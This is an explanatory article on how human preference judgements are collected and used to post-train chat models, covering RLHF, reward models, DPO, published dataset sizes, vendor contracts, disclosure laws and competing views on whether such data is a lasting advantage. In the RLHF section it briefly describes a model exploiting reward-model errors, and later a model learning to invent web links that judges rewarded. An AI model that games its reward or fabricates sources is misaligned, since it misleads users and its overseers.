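# Human preference data as a commercial advantage in chat models

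## How human judgements are used to train a chat model

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model that answers questions and follows instructions in conversation. Developers build one in two stages. In *pretraining*, they train a large neural network to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous collection of text. This produces a *base model*. *Post-training* is everything that follows, and it has relied heavily on paid human work. Companies hire people to write good answers for the model to imitate and to judge which of two answers is better, and they publish little of this data. People in and around the industry disagree about whether owning it keeps a company ahead of its rivals. Much of that disagreement depends on how developers use the data in training.

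### From a base model to an assistant

A base model continues text. Given a question, it produces whatever would plausibly come next in a document containing that question, which may not be an answer. OpenAI sold access to one such model, GPT-3. Fortune (2022) reported that when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might well begin writing similar phrases, as if the request were one line in a list of writing exercises. The material for an answer was often still in the model, and customers could retrieve it with carefully built prompts, for instance by placing a few example questions and answers before their own question.

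*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models, which answered requests directly. The first step was *instruction tuning*. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale AI, a *data vendor* (a company that recruits people to produce training data for AI developers). The contractors wrote answers to requests such as "Write a story about a wise frog", and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the pairs of prompt and answer, which are called *instruction data*. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining, with each adjustment making the next word of the written answer more probable. After enough examples, the model answers the questions it is given.

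OpenAI researchers had already met the limits of imitation while training models to summarise Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) pointed out that the imitation objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, since both depart from the reference text. The model also learns to reproduce poor examples along with good ones. Comparisons add information that instruction data lacks, namely which answers are better than others.

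### Collecting comparisons

For each prompt, the instruction-tuned model writes several answers and a person ranks them. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine at a time. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each pair yields one *comparison*, which consists of a prompt, two answers and the person's choice between them. A collection of comparisons is called *preference data*. Some developers also ask people how strongly they prefer the answer they chose. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale but reduced each judgement to a plain choice before training.

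Comparisons are attractive because judging is easier than writing. In *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training, Lambert points out that many people who could not write a good short poem about an optimistic goldfish can still pick the better of two. The Reddit project produced some evidence that this matters for training. Stiennon and colleagues started with models that had learned from human writing and trained them on people's comparisons of summaries. Judges then preferred the models' summaries to those the Reddit posters had written themselves. They chose the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) 61% of the time. For a model with 6.7 billion, the figure was still about 65% after a correction for length. The human summaries were not an especially high standard, however, since ordinary Reddit users wrote them and the judges gave top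 marks to only 23%.

A comparison records only that one person thought one answer better than another, and the preferred answer may still be wrong. If two answers to a tax question both contain errors, the judge picks the less damaging one, and the model can learn from that choice too. Each choice also combines judgements of accuracy, tone, length and layout without recording which of them mattered. People also disagree about which answer is better. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI's own researchers did no better when they compared summaries in the earlier project, so careless contractors are probably not the main cause.

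### Turning choices into a score

During training, a chat model writes far more answers than people could read. Developers therefore train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answers the judges would choose. OpenAI made its reward model from an instruction-tuned model by replacing the last layer, which picks words, with one that outputs a single number. A higher number means a person will probably like the answer more.

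A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the choices. If answers A and B have the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose that A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. Then exp(2.0) is about 7.39, exp(1.0) is about 2.72, and 7.39 divided by their sum is 0.73. The reward model in effect predicts a 73% chance that the judge picks A. The *loss* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice. If the judge picked A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the judge picked B, which had only a 27% chance, the loss is about 1.31. Training lowers the average loss over the dataset, so the choices that the reward model got most wrong have the largest effect on the model.

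The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would also give 73%. A reward model built this way has no natural zero and no threshold above which an answer counts as correct, because the comparisons used to train it contain no such information. OpenAI set a zero by convention, shifting the scale so that the answers the contractors had written averaged 0.

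Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether their reward models had only learned the quirks of a few individuals. They split the contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the fifth group's choices 70% of the time, compared with 72% for the contractors whose judgements they had been trained on. That is close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other.

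### Training the chat model against the score

The reward model then replaces the human judge. The chat model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation for this step. The whole procedure, from collecting human comparisons to optimising the chat model, is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

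A reward model is only an approximation of human judgement, and a chat model that optimises against it hard enough will find its errors: text that scores well and that people dislike. Developers guard against this by charging the model for drifting away from its starting point, usually the instruction-tuned model. The quantity to maximise becomes

score − β × ln(P(new) / P(start))

where P(new) is the probability of the answer under the model in training, P(start) is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the charge. With β at 0.1, say, an answer that has become a thousand times more probable than it was at the start loses about 0.7 points. Researchers call this the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for it. The penalty preserves variety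 in the model's answers, and it keeps those answers close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned to score.

In OpenAI's tests, contractors liked the output of plain GPT-3 least. They liked it better with careful prompting, better still after instruction tuning, and best after RLHF. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the training as a way to "unlock" capabilities that GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. If that description is right, human data in this period mostly determined how much of a base model's ability users could access, and added little new ability.

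RLHF is also awkward to run because it uses several models at once and needs a good deal of tuning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to train without a separate reward model. It showed that the best possible chat model under the RLHF objective implies a score for every answer. The score is β times the logarithm of the ratio P(new) / P(start), plus a term that is the same for all answers to a prompt and so cancels in any comparison. A developer can put this score into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the chat model directly on the comparisons, with no reinforcement learning. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes the method as a standard alternative for open-weight models, whose parameters the developer releases. The method makes training cheaper but still requires comparison data.

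### Whose answers the judges compare

Comparisons are *on-policy* when the answers come from the model in training or a close relative. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model that acts.) Each family of models has its own typical phrasing and mistakes, so a reward model trained only on another family's answers will score the answers of the model in training less reliably.

The InstructGPT procedure allowed OpenAI to collect fresh comparisons on its current best model, fit a new reward model, train again and repeat, although in practice most of its comparisons came from the instruction-tuned models. Lambert concedes that the need for on-policy data "is not well documented", but notes that the developers of early Claude models and of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, reported gains from several successive rounds. If the need is real, a stock of comparisons is more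 useful for its owner's models than for a rival's, and becomes less useful as the owner's models change. Instruction data is less affected, because developers train a base model on it directly and it does not depend on a contrast between two of the model's own answers.

### Signals that do not come from human judges

Developers can now replace or supplement human comparisons in several ways. *AI feedback* is comparisons or scores supplied by a model instead of a person. In one early version, Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers against a list of written principles, which saves human labour and makes the result depend on how good the principles are. *Distillation* is training one model on the outputs of another. It can give a developer some of the benefit of a competitor's post-training without access to the data behind it.

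A *verifiable reward* is a training signal from an automatic check, such as matching an answer to a mathematics problem against the known solution or running tests on code. Such a check can establish whether an answer is correct, which a comparison cannot do. It can also produce comparisons without human judgement. For example, if a prompt requires a reply in lower case, a few lines of code can find one answer that complies and one that does not.

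Many tasks have no single right answer but do have recognisable standards. For these, developers use a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that a person or a model uses to grade an answer. An *RL environment* is a simulated workplace or program, such as a mock accounting system, in which a model attempts tasks and software scores the outcome. Human experts still write the criteria and design the tasks.

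### Data, skill and product

People who call human data a company's advantage may mean the data itself, the skill to collect and use it, or a product that keeps generating it. A company can have any one of these without the others.

The data is the stored prompts, answers and choices. A company can lock it up, and a competitor might buy or reconstruct something equivalent.

The skill is harder to see from outside. It includes writing instructions for the judges, choosing the right people, spotting systematic biases (judges tend to favour longer answers, for instance) and having a training pipeline ready when the data arrives. Lambert describes a typical contract in which comparisons come in weekly batches over about six weeks. The buyer discards much of the early material and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. A first-time team may see little improvement and still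 be paying for comparisons between answers from a model it does not trust. This is one practitioner's account, but the history of direct preference optimisation also suggests that the skill takes time to develop. The method was public from May 2023, but according to Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, people took until about the autumn to work out the right data and settings.

A product helps a company train its models because users supply training material. OpenAI's contractors had to write prompts for its first instruction-tuned models, because customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions. Once customers could try an early InstructGPT model, their own requests became the main source of training prompts. Products can also record which outputs users prefer. ChatGPT has at times shown a user two answers and asked which is better, and the image generator Midjourney offers several pictures and uses the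 selections to train its models. Some companies use such choices only to evaluate one model against another.

A rival with money can commission data and hire people with the skill, but it cannot buy several hundred million users. An advantage of any of these kinds counts as *lasting* here if a well-funded rival could not match it within a model generation or two. A lead that disappears with the competitor's next release does not count, even if it earned its owner a great deal in the meantime.

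## What developers have disclosed about their preference and instruction data

Most of the public record dates from 2022 to 2024, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published figures for their human data and explained how they had collected it. Their reports on later models contain far less of this information, so outside estimates of current datasets still tend to start from the early figures.

### The numbers from 2022 to 2024

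OpenAI published its figures in the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the comparisons Anthropic collected for an early assistant. Meta gave figures for two open-weight models in *Llama 2* (2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

| Developer and model | Year | Written answers | Comparisons | Who judged | What the developer released |
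|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | 2022 | 12,725 training examples | Rankings for 33,207 training prompts; no total for pairs | About 40 screened contractors | Labelling instructions, since deleted |
| Anthropic, early assistant | 2022 | None used | About 162,000 | US crowd workers, mostly a small group of regulars | The comparisons and excerpts from the instructions |
| Meta, Llama 2 | 2023 | 27,540 | 1,418,091 | Annotators; number not disclosed | No human data |
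| Meta, Llama 3 | 2024 | "Small amounts"; no count | Shares by topic; no count | Annotators; number not disclosed | No human data |

These counts are not directly comparable. Each of OpenAI's rankings yields six to 36 pairs, so its training total was between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus any ties. But pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Meta showed its Llama 2 annotators only two answers at a time, mainly to cover more varied prompts. Its 1.4 million comparisons probably contain much more information than the same number of pairs taken from rankings.

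The count of OpenAI's written answers also overstates how much writing they contained. Its staff made several training examples from a single instruction by attaching different sets of sample questions and answers. Half of the answers to contractors' own prompts were no more than 18 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Based on the average lengths in the paper, the written answers totaled about 620,000 tokens, roughly the length of five novels.

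Anthropic did not train on human-written answers. It started with a model trained to behave as if a fixed prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless were always present, and collected comparisons in three batches. The first batch compared the starting model's answers and had 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. The second had 52,000 for helpfulness and 2,000 for harmlessness. For this batch, the model usually wrote 16 candidates for each answer, and an early reward model picked the best to show to the workers. The third had 22,000 comparisons, all for helpfulness, and used answers from RLHF-trained models that Anthropic replaced about once a week for five weeks. When Anthropic reviewed its workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, about 20 of them had produced some 80% of the data.

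Meta began training Llama 2 with public instruction data but found much of it poor. It set aside millions of examples and instead used answers it commissioned through vendors, stopping after it had collected 27,540. In a check of 180 examples, the trained model's answers were often as good as the human-written ones, so Meta shifted its effort to collecting comparisons between answers. Meta also found that data from different vendors could produce markedly different models, which suggests that the number of examples bought is a poor measure of their value.

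By Llama 3, models wrote most of the instruction data. Meta took prompts from its annotators, had its best current model write between 10 and 30 answers to each, and kept the answer its reward model scored highest. People still influenced these examples through the prompts and the comparisons used to train the reward model. In *A recipe for frontier model post-training*, a 2024 article for his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert recalls that his rule of thumb used to be 10,000 good instructions and 100,000 comparisons. He thought the scale of the early work already looked antiquated.

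### What the comparisons contain

About 46% of the customer prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data asked for a piece of writing, 12% were open questions, 11% asked for ideas and 8% were chat. Rewriting, summarising, classifying and extracting information made up most of the rest. At least 96% of the data was in English. OpenAI took no more than 200 prompts from any one user and removed personal information from the training set.

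Meta's human comparisons for Llama 3 in 2024 were still mostly about everyday requests. "General English", which included factual questions and precise instructions, made up 82% of them, coding 7%, reasoning and tool use 6%, and other languages 5%. The instruction data had larger shares of reasoning and tool use (21%) and code (15%). Meta generated more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples, partly because this cost less than human annotation and did not depend on the annotators' expertise.

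Most of these comparisons came from conversations. Anthropic's workers wrote a message, chose between two answers and continued from the chosen one, so a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Meta's conversations averaged 3.9 turns for Llama 2 and 3.8 for Llama 3. Examples also grew longer, from an average of about 250 tokens in Anthropic's helpfulness data to 800 in Llama 2's data and 1,040 in Llama 3's. Meta took the increase from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a sign that the tasks had become more complex.

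Both companies separated helpfulness from safety. In Anthropic's safety sessions, workers tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the *more* harmful of each pair, which training then treated as the worse one. This let them exploit the model's weaknesses, but the conversations drifted steadily towards bad behaviour. Bai and colleagues believed this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to have people choose the better answer.

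Meta wrote separate annotation instructions for helpfulness and safety and trained a reward model for each. Its safety annotators also recorded whether each answer was safe, and Meta excluded comparisons in which they had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. In 18% of the remaining safety comparisons, only the preferred answer was safe. Both answers were safe in 47%, and in the other 35% annotators were choosing between two unsafe answers.

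Developers recorded more than a bare choice, though they used the extra information in different ways. OpenAI's contractors rated each answer from 1 to 7 and noted, for example, whether it gave harmful advice or ignored the request. Meta's annotators marked the preferred answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (for Llama 3, "marginally better"). For Llama 2, Meta put this judgement into the reward model's loss by subtracting a margin, m, from the difference in scores:

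loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which turns a difference in scores into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, the loss is 0.31 without a margin. With a margin of 1, it rises to 0.69, and training pushes the scores further apart. Meta used a larger margin when one answer was clearly preferred than when the two were close.

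For Llama 3, Meta trained only on pairs that annotators had placed in the top two levels of preference and discarded those with similar answers. Anthropic likewise dropped comparisons at the weakest level of preference. A developer may therefore buy many more comparisons than it uses, and a reported dataset size can refer to either the number bought or the number used.

For part of the Llama 3 data, annotators also improved the answer they had chosen, either by editing it or by telling the model what to change. Meta then ranked the edited version first, the original choice second and the rejected answer last. This gave the model a better example than either of its original answers. Anthropic had tried something similar, but edits affected less than 10% of its last batch of data.

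### What developers tell the judges

Developers rarely publish their labelling instructions, which tell judges, for example, whether to prefer a useful answer that is slightly wrong or an accurate one that is unhelpful. OpenAI released its InstructGPT instructions in 2022 and later deleted them. Lambert recovered the document and hosts a copy.

The instructions called for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer follows the user's intention in clear language, without rambling. A truthful answer does not invent details, and it corrects false premises, such as the one in a question about why Hillary Clinton went to jail. A harmless answer does not cause physical, psychological or social harm. For most tasks, judges were to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. They could choose a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful or harmless,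 unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medicine, law or loan applications. In borderline cases, they were to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

OpenAI wrote this version of the instructions for the final evaluations. When contractors were labelling the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first, because doing otherwise raised difficult questions about when the model should refuse. The best-known public example of such instructions therefore doesn't show the priorities used to produce the training data. Ouyang and colleagues state this, but someone who read only the instructions would probably assume they applied to the training data too.

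Anthropic gave its workers more discretion. Bai and colleagues mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a variety of opinions would be as useful as a smaller, more tightly controlled dataset. They did provide worked examples, including one about the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. Workers were never to reward an answer that quoted an exact fare, because the model had no access to prices. A good answer included that limitation, a rough estimate and a suggestion to use a search engine.

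OpenAI chose its judges by testing how well candidates agreed with its researchers and how carefully they wrote about sensitive subjects, while Anthropic looked at the quality and variety of workers' conversations. Anthropic's researchers later agreed with its workers on only about 63% of comparisons, a lower rate than in OpenAI's projects. Anthropic could not easily fix this, because workers who raised harder topics tended to get lower agreement scores.

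Both companies surveyed their judges. Of the 19 contractors who replied to OpenAI, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Anthropic recruited its Mechanical Turk workers in the United States after finding in spot checks that its international pool did considerably worse work. When judges have this much discretion, who they are can affect what a model learns to treat as a good answer.

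### How a company buys comparisons

Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* describes a data purchase from the buyer's side. The six-week contract in his example costs about $500,000, which he considers small.

Vendors can organise only so many workers at once, and they favour customers with large budgets or well-known names, so an unknown company may struggle to get data quickly. Vendors often discount the first batches to win repeat business. The default contract often forbids the buyer to publish the data, so some of it stays private even where the buyer might have been willing to release it. Lambert also reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action.

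The buyer and vendor then agree on a schedule and a long instruction document that covers priorities and awkward cases. Vendors book people for mathematics and coding weeks ahead, so a buyer whose model is late cannot simply postpone the work. By the start date, the buyer needs a running model for the judges to use, a training pipeline that accepts the new comparisons, and evaluations to test whether the comparisons help. Without these, the buyer cannot give the vendor useful corrections in time to act on them.

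The early batches contain the most waste because the buyer and vendor are still finding out where the instructions are unclear or judges misunderstand them. Lambert thinks companies probably spend millions of dollars on datasets that never go into a final model, and treats this as a normal cost of business.

The published projects followed a similar schedule. Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches, and Lambert counts 14 of them. The price is harder to check because it rests on one practitioner's experience. In his Interconnects article, Lambert estimated from the Llama 2 figures and industry rumours that Meta had spent $10 million to $20 million or more on preference data for the final Llama 3.1 model alone, equivalent to 20 to 40 contracts of the size in his example. Most academic groups could not afford that, but it is a small sum for a company that can afford to train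 a leading model, so the price alone would not keep out a well-funded rival.

### What is openly available

Meta used publicly available collections of human judgements to start training the Llama 2 reward models before its own data arrived. These collections contained about 1.5 million comparisons. More than a million came from votes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and so concerned answers that people had written. OpenAI's comparisons of summaries supplied another 177,000 and Anthropic's release 166,000. Meta saw no harm from continuing to train on this data. The public collection was as large as Meta's private one, but much of it had little to do with conversations with a chat model.

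Other projects came closer to what the developers buy. OpenAssistant, a volunteer effort, released about 161,000 messages in 35 languages in 2023, along with ratings of their quality. Lambert's former team at the AI company Hugging Face commissioned another dataset, No Robots, in the same way the large developers commission theirs. It contains instruction data, in the form of 10,000 prompts with written answers, but no comparisons.

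The chip maker NVIDIA, which also develops the open-weight Nemotron models, has released the most substantial recent preference sets. HelpSteer2 (2024) has about 10,000 pairs of answers, and HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) has about 40,000. The answers in the newer set come from 17 models, with two different models answering each prompt. Between three and five people judged each pair on a six-step scale. NVIDIA removed a pair if anyone had marked both answers as invalid, and otherwise kept the three judgements that agreed most closely. The newer set is about a thirty-fifth the size of Meta's Llama 2 collection, and because its answers come from many models, it is not on-policy for any one developer.

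Lambert writes in his textbook that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He names the HelpSteer sets as the largest recent releases. In his lecture, he instead says that "very few" open models meet this standard and gives HelpSteer as the best example. A newcomer can obtain tens of thousands of carefully judged public comparisons, but there is no public equivalent of the million or more that Meta collected in 2023.

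### What reports from 2025 and 2026 contain

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined the public documents for the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen model families. Chalkidis asked ten questions about each family, including how the developer had chosen its judges, how much preference data it had collected and whether it had published any. He graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (a complete account). Only early documents on GPT, Claude and Llama provided high-quality information, and disclosure fell sharply or stopped in later releases. OpenAI reported that it had collected additional comparisons for GPT-4 but did not say how many. Chalkidis found no count for Gemini or Gemma. For Llama 4, Meta reported only that it had combined human data from vendors with synthetic data.

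Newer documents from the closed developers continue the pattern. In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, a report that accompanies a model's release, OpenAI listed information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate" among its sources. OpenAI used the same words in its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covers training data in less than a page, describing a "proprietary mix" of information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. In another document, Anthropic states that human trainers review Claude's responses during training, "over thousands of iterations". People evidently still judge answers, but these statements don't show how many people do so or for which parts of training.

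Chinese developers publish more about their methods in general, though not always about human judgement. According to Chalkidis, Alibaba's Qwen 2 report (2024) described annotators ranking several answers to each instruction, and its Qwen 2.5 report listed six criteria, including truthfulness, conciseness and the avoidance of bias. For Qwen 3 (2025), Alibaba mentioned only improving helpfulness, engagement and style. DeepSeek's paper on R1, published in Nature in September 2025, reported 66,000 preference pairs for helpfulness, but another DeepSeek model had judged them. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2 mentions a mixture of public and in-house preference data without giving its size.

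Chalkidis's survey gives three explanations for the decline more weight than secrecy, though it does not rule secrecy out. Developers now write mainly about reasoning and new abilities, they may have nothing new to report about human feedback, and they have replaced much of it with AI feedback and automatic checks. The third explanation matters most here, because a company that hardly uses human comparisons has little to keep secret. Statements from OpenAI and Anthropic show that people still do some of this work, but not whether the companies' private stocks of comparisons are large or modest.

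### What the law requires

Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) write in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the summaries are meant to increase transparency and help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a standard form as a "common minimal baseline".

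OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) discloses little about human feedback. The form has separate sections for public datasets, licensed and other private data, web crawling, user data and synthetic data. OpenAI described its vendors' work in two sentences under "other sources". It wrote that OpenAI and its vendors create data to improve the models on many tasks, and gave the example of "experienced professionals" who produced data representing real knowledge work. The summary does not name the vendors or mention preference comparisons, the number of people involved or their instructions.

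The size bands on the form are too broad to show how much human preference data a developer used. OpenAI ticked the highest band for text, more than 10 trillion tokens. All of Meta's comparisons for Llama 2 would come to about 1.1 billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of that threshold, so a developer could use ten times as much human data and still tick the same band.

Many summaries are vague even on subjects the form does cover. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* graded 80 of them and reported vague and incomplete information. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* noted that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the form asks for them.

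A California law, AB 2013, looks more promising as written because it requires companies to disclose the number and types of data points in their datasets. Johnston argues in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Anthropic and its peers are not taking the law seriously. Johnston suspects from the style of Anthropic's disclosure that Claude wrote it, though that would not make the contents false. Neither law has so far led to a public count of comparisons for a leading model.

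### From instructions to behaviour

Outsiders can read what a company says it wants from its model, as in OpenAI's Model Spec, and they can test what the model does. But they cannot see the instructions that judges received or the choices those judges made. Lambert calls this an "unaudited gap" and points out that nobody outside the companies can check whether a trained model reflects what its judges were told to reward.

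For its 2022 project, Anthropic told workers to be very careful not to reward false statements and warned them that the model often invented web addresses. But Bai and colleagues found that workers often preferred answers with links that did not work. A model trained on those choices could learn to invent links despite the instructions. Anthropic released the comparisons and parts of the instructions, so anyone can look for such cases. Without similar disclosures, an outsider who sees a current model invent a source cannot tell whether the instructions neglected accuracy, the judges overlooked the error, or the model learned to do this elsewhere in training.

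## Four views on whether the data is a lasting advantage

Companies disclose too little for outsiders to measure what their human data is worth. People argue instead from partial evidence, such as how quickly rivals have caught up or what the leading companies are willing to pay for. Most of the arguments belong to one of four views:

- The *lasting-advantage view* is that private post-training data, together with the skill to use it, keeps the leaders ahead.
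- The *head-start view* accepts that the data gives a real lead, but expects rivals to copy, replace or buy it soon.
- The *base-model view* is that differences between models come mainly from pretraining, computing power and algorithms.
- The *moved-advantage view* is that comparisons have become ordinary and the scarce data now consists of expert-written tasks, rubrics and RL environments.

Some people agree with parts of more than one view. Many of them use *moat*, an investing term that Warren Buffett made famous, to mean a lasting advantage that protects a company from competitors.

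### The lasting-advantage view

The argument starts from the claim that post-training determines much of what users notice about a model. The data for it isn't available on the web, so each company has to commission or generate its own. Companies learn what to commission by training models and seeing what goes wrong. The leaders have more of this experience and more users to learn from, so each generation of models leaves them better prepared to build the next.

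In the 2024 interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Schulman, who was then leading post-training at OpenAI, whether better post-training was a moat. Schulman called it "something of a moat". He said that building a model with all the functions people care about is complex and takes many skilled people, a lot of accumulated research, and "tacit knowledge and organizational knowledge" that a company can't get just by reading. He added that the companies with the most serious pretraining efforts also seemed to have the most serious post-training efforts, so a newcomer would have to build both.

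His answer is mostly about skill, and later developments have probably strengthened it. Interconnects reported in June 2026 that some developers now have separate teams train specialist models in areas like mathematics and code, then train a final model on what the specialists have learned. It called the ability to spread post-training across an organisation "a big win". In *Lessons from Nathan Lambert*, Buteau quotes Lambert from October 2026 on how companies choose their data: "you buy in mass, and then you figure out what works". A company that buys this way needs enough experience to recognise failed purchases, as well as the money to absorb them.

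The clearest case that the data itself is a lasting advantage is in two articles from SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Dylan Patel and Kourabi (2025) headed one passage "Data is the moat". Their example was Qwen 3, for which Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in one stage of reinforcement learning. The questions had to be new to the model, cover many subjects, and be as hard as the model could handle, so finding them took a lot of filtering and many trial runs. A small dataset can therefore be expensive to reproduce, and its size is a poor measure of how well it protects its owner from competitors.

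*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) contrasts this with pretraining, "where everyone had access to the same data". It reports that most makers of RL environments are small firms that focus on one to three customers, usually under exclusive contracts. The earlier article called user behaviour "ultimately the most important dataset". The later one gives the example of Cursor and Windsurf, two makers of coding tools that used their users' data to help train competitive models without a large developer's resources. If user data is a lasting advantage, it may belong to whichever company has the right product, not necessarily to one of today's leading model developers.

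The heads of two large data vendors make the strongest claims. In the Lenny's Podcast episode *The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini* (2025), the host asked Edwin Chen of Surge AI why Claude had been better than other models at coding and writing for so long. Chen said data was "a big part" of the answer. For instance, a developer that wants better front-end code has to decide how much it cares about visual design versus efficiency or correctness, how much synthetic data to mix in, and whether to chase public benchmarks. Chen thinks these decisions depend on taste, and calls post-training partly "an art". In a talk that Sequoia Capital published in 2026 as *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, named compute, algorithms and datasets as the three pillars of a company's AI strategy and said data is "often the most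 differentiating factor".

Both men sell the product they are praising. Chen's business also complicates his argument. His host introduced Surge as a supplier to every frontier developer, and if that is right, Anthropic's rivals could hire it too. The difference would then have to come from what Anthropic asked for and how it used the results, which again makes skill more important than having the data.

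Two other sources have less to gain. *Layered Data Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) uses Google's search monopoly as a case study and finds that market power lies increasingly in controlling how future data is generated and who can get it, more than in the data a company already has. Lambert reports that frontier labs "still treat human preference data as a competitive moat", even though academic studies find that synthetic preferences perform about as well. The companies know more about their own results than academics do, but keeping data secret has little downside for them, so they might do it even if they were unsure of its value.

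After Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, Rickard suggested in *The RLHF Advantage* that base models would become commodities and that a well-made reward model could turn them into differentiated products.

If the lasting-advantage view is right, gaps between chat models should persist over several generations, even between companies with similar computing power. A newcomer that buys as much data as a leader should get less out of it. Companies should keep paying for human judgement even after AI judges become good and cheap. Models should also become less alike. According to the podcast notes *Edwin Chen on AI Data Quality*, Chen once expected models to become interchangeable but now expects each company's values to set its models apart.

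### The head-start view

Schulman gave the main argument against a lasting advantage in the same answer. A competitor can train on the outputs of someone else's model, or use that model as a judge to make comparisons. "That catches you up to a large extent," he said. He thought the biggest companies probably avoided this, because it broke terms of service and would hurt their pride, but he expected smaller ones to do it to get started.

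Schulman also suspected that some copying happened by accident. A contractor hired to write answers may paste the task into a rival's chatbot and hand in the result, so the company pays for human data but receives the rival's model outputs. He offered this as one possible reason why chatbots sounded so alike.

The best-known statement of the head-start view is an internal Google memo. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it for SemiAnalysis in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, after an anonymous person shared it on a public Discord server, but stressed that they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) identified the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, and reported that the memo had appeared within the company in early April.

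Sernau wrote it a month after Meta's LLaMA had leaked to the public. LLaMA was a capable base model with no instruction tuning or RLHF, and volunteers had already added both. He gave several reasons why the large companies' advantage would not hold:

- A technique called low-rank adaptation had made fine-tuning very cheap. It trains a small set of adjustments instead of changing every parameter, and cost about $100 for the most popular sizes of model.
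- Small, carefully selected datasets worked well. People made them by keeping the best answers from existing models or borrowing from other projects, and then gave them away.
- Google could not keep its methods secret while its researchers regularly left for other companies.

Sernau concluded, "We have no secret sauce." Part of his evidence was that OpenAssistant had released its human feedback data, along with a model that people chose over ChatGPT 48.3% of the time. He thought the release had made RLHF cheap and easy for small groups, which could not attempt it before.

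Other evidence in the memo was weaker. Sernau credited the model Vicuna with "parity" with Google's Bard based on scores from GPT-4, a method he himself called suspect. He also cited Koala, another model, which people preferred to ChatGPT or had no preference about more than half the time, but this measure counted every tie in Koala's favour. Tests like these could show that a cheap model gave pleasant answers to ordinary requests, but not that it could match ChatGPT on difficult work.

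Sernau also forecast that open models would overtake OpenAI's, which had not happened by late 2026. But the head-start view does not depend on that forecast, because a follower may always be somewhat behind even if no single lead lasts.

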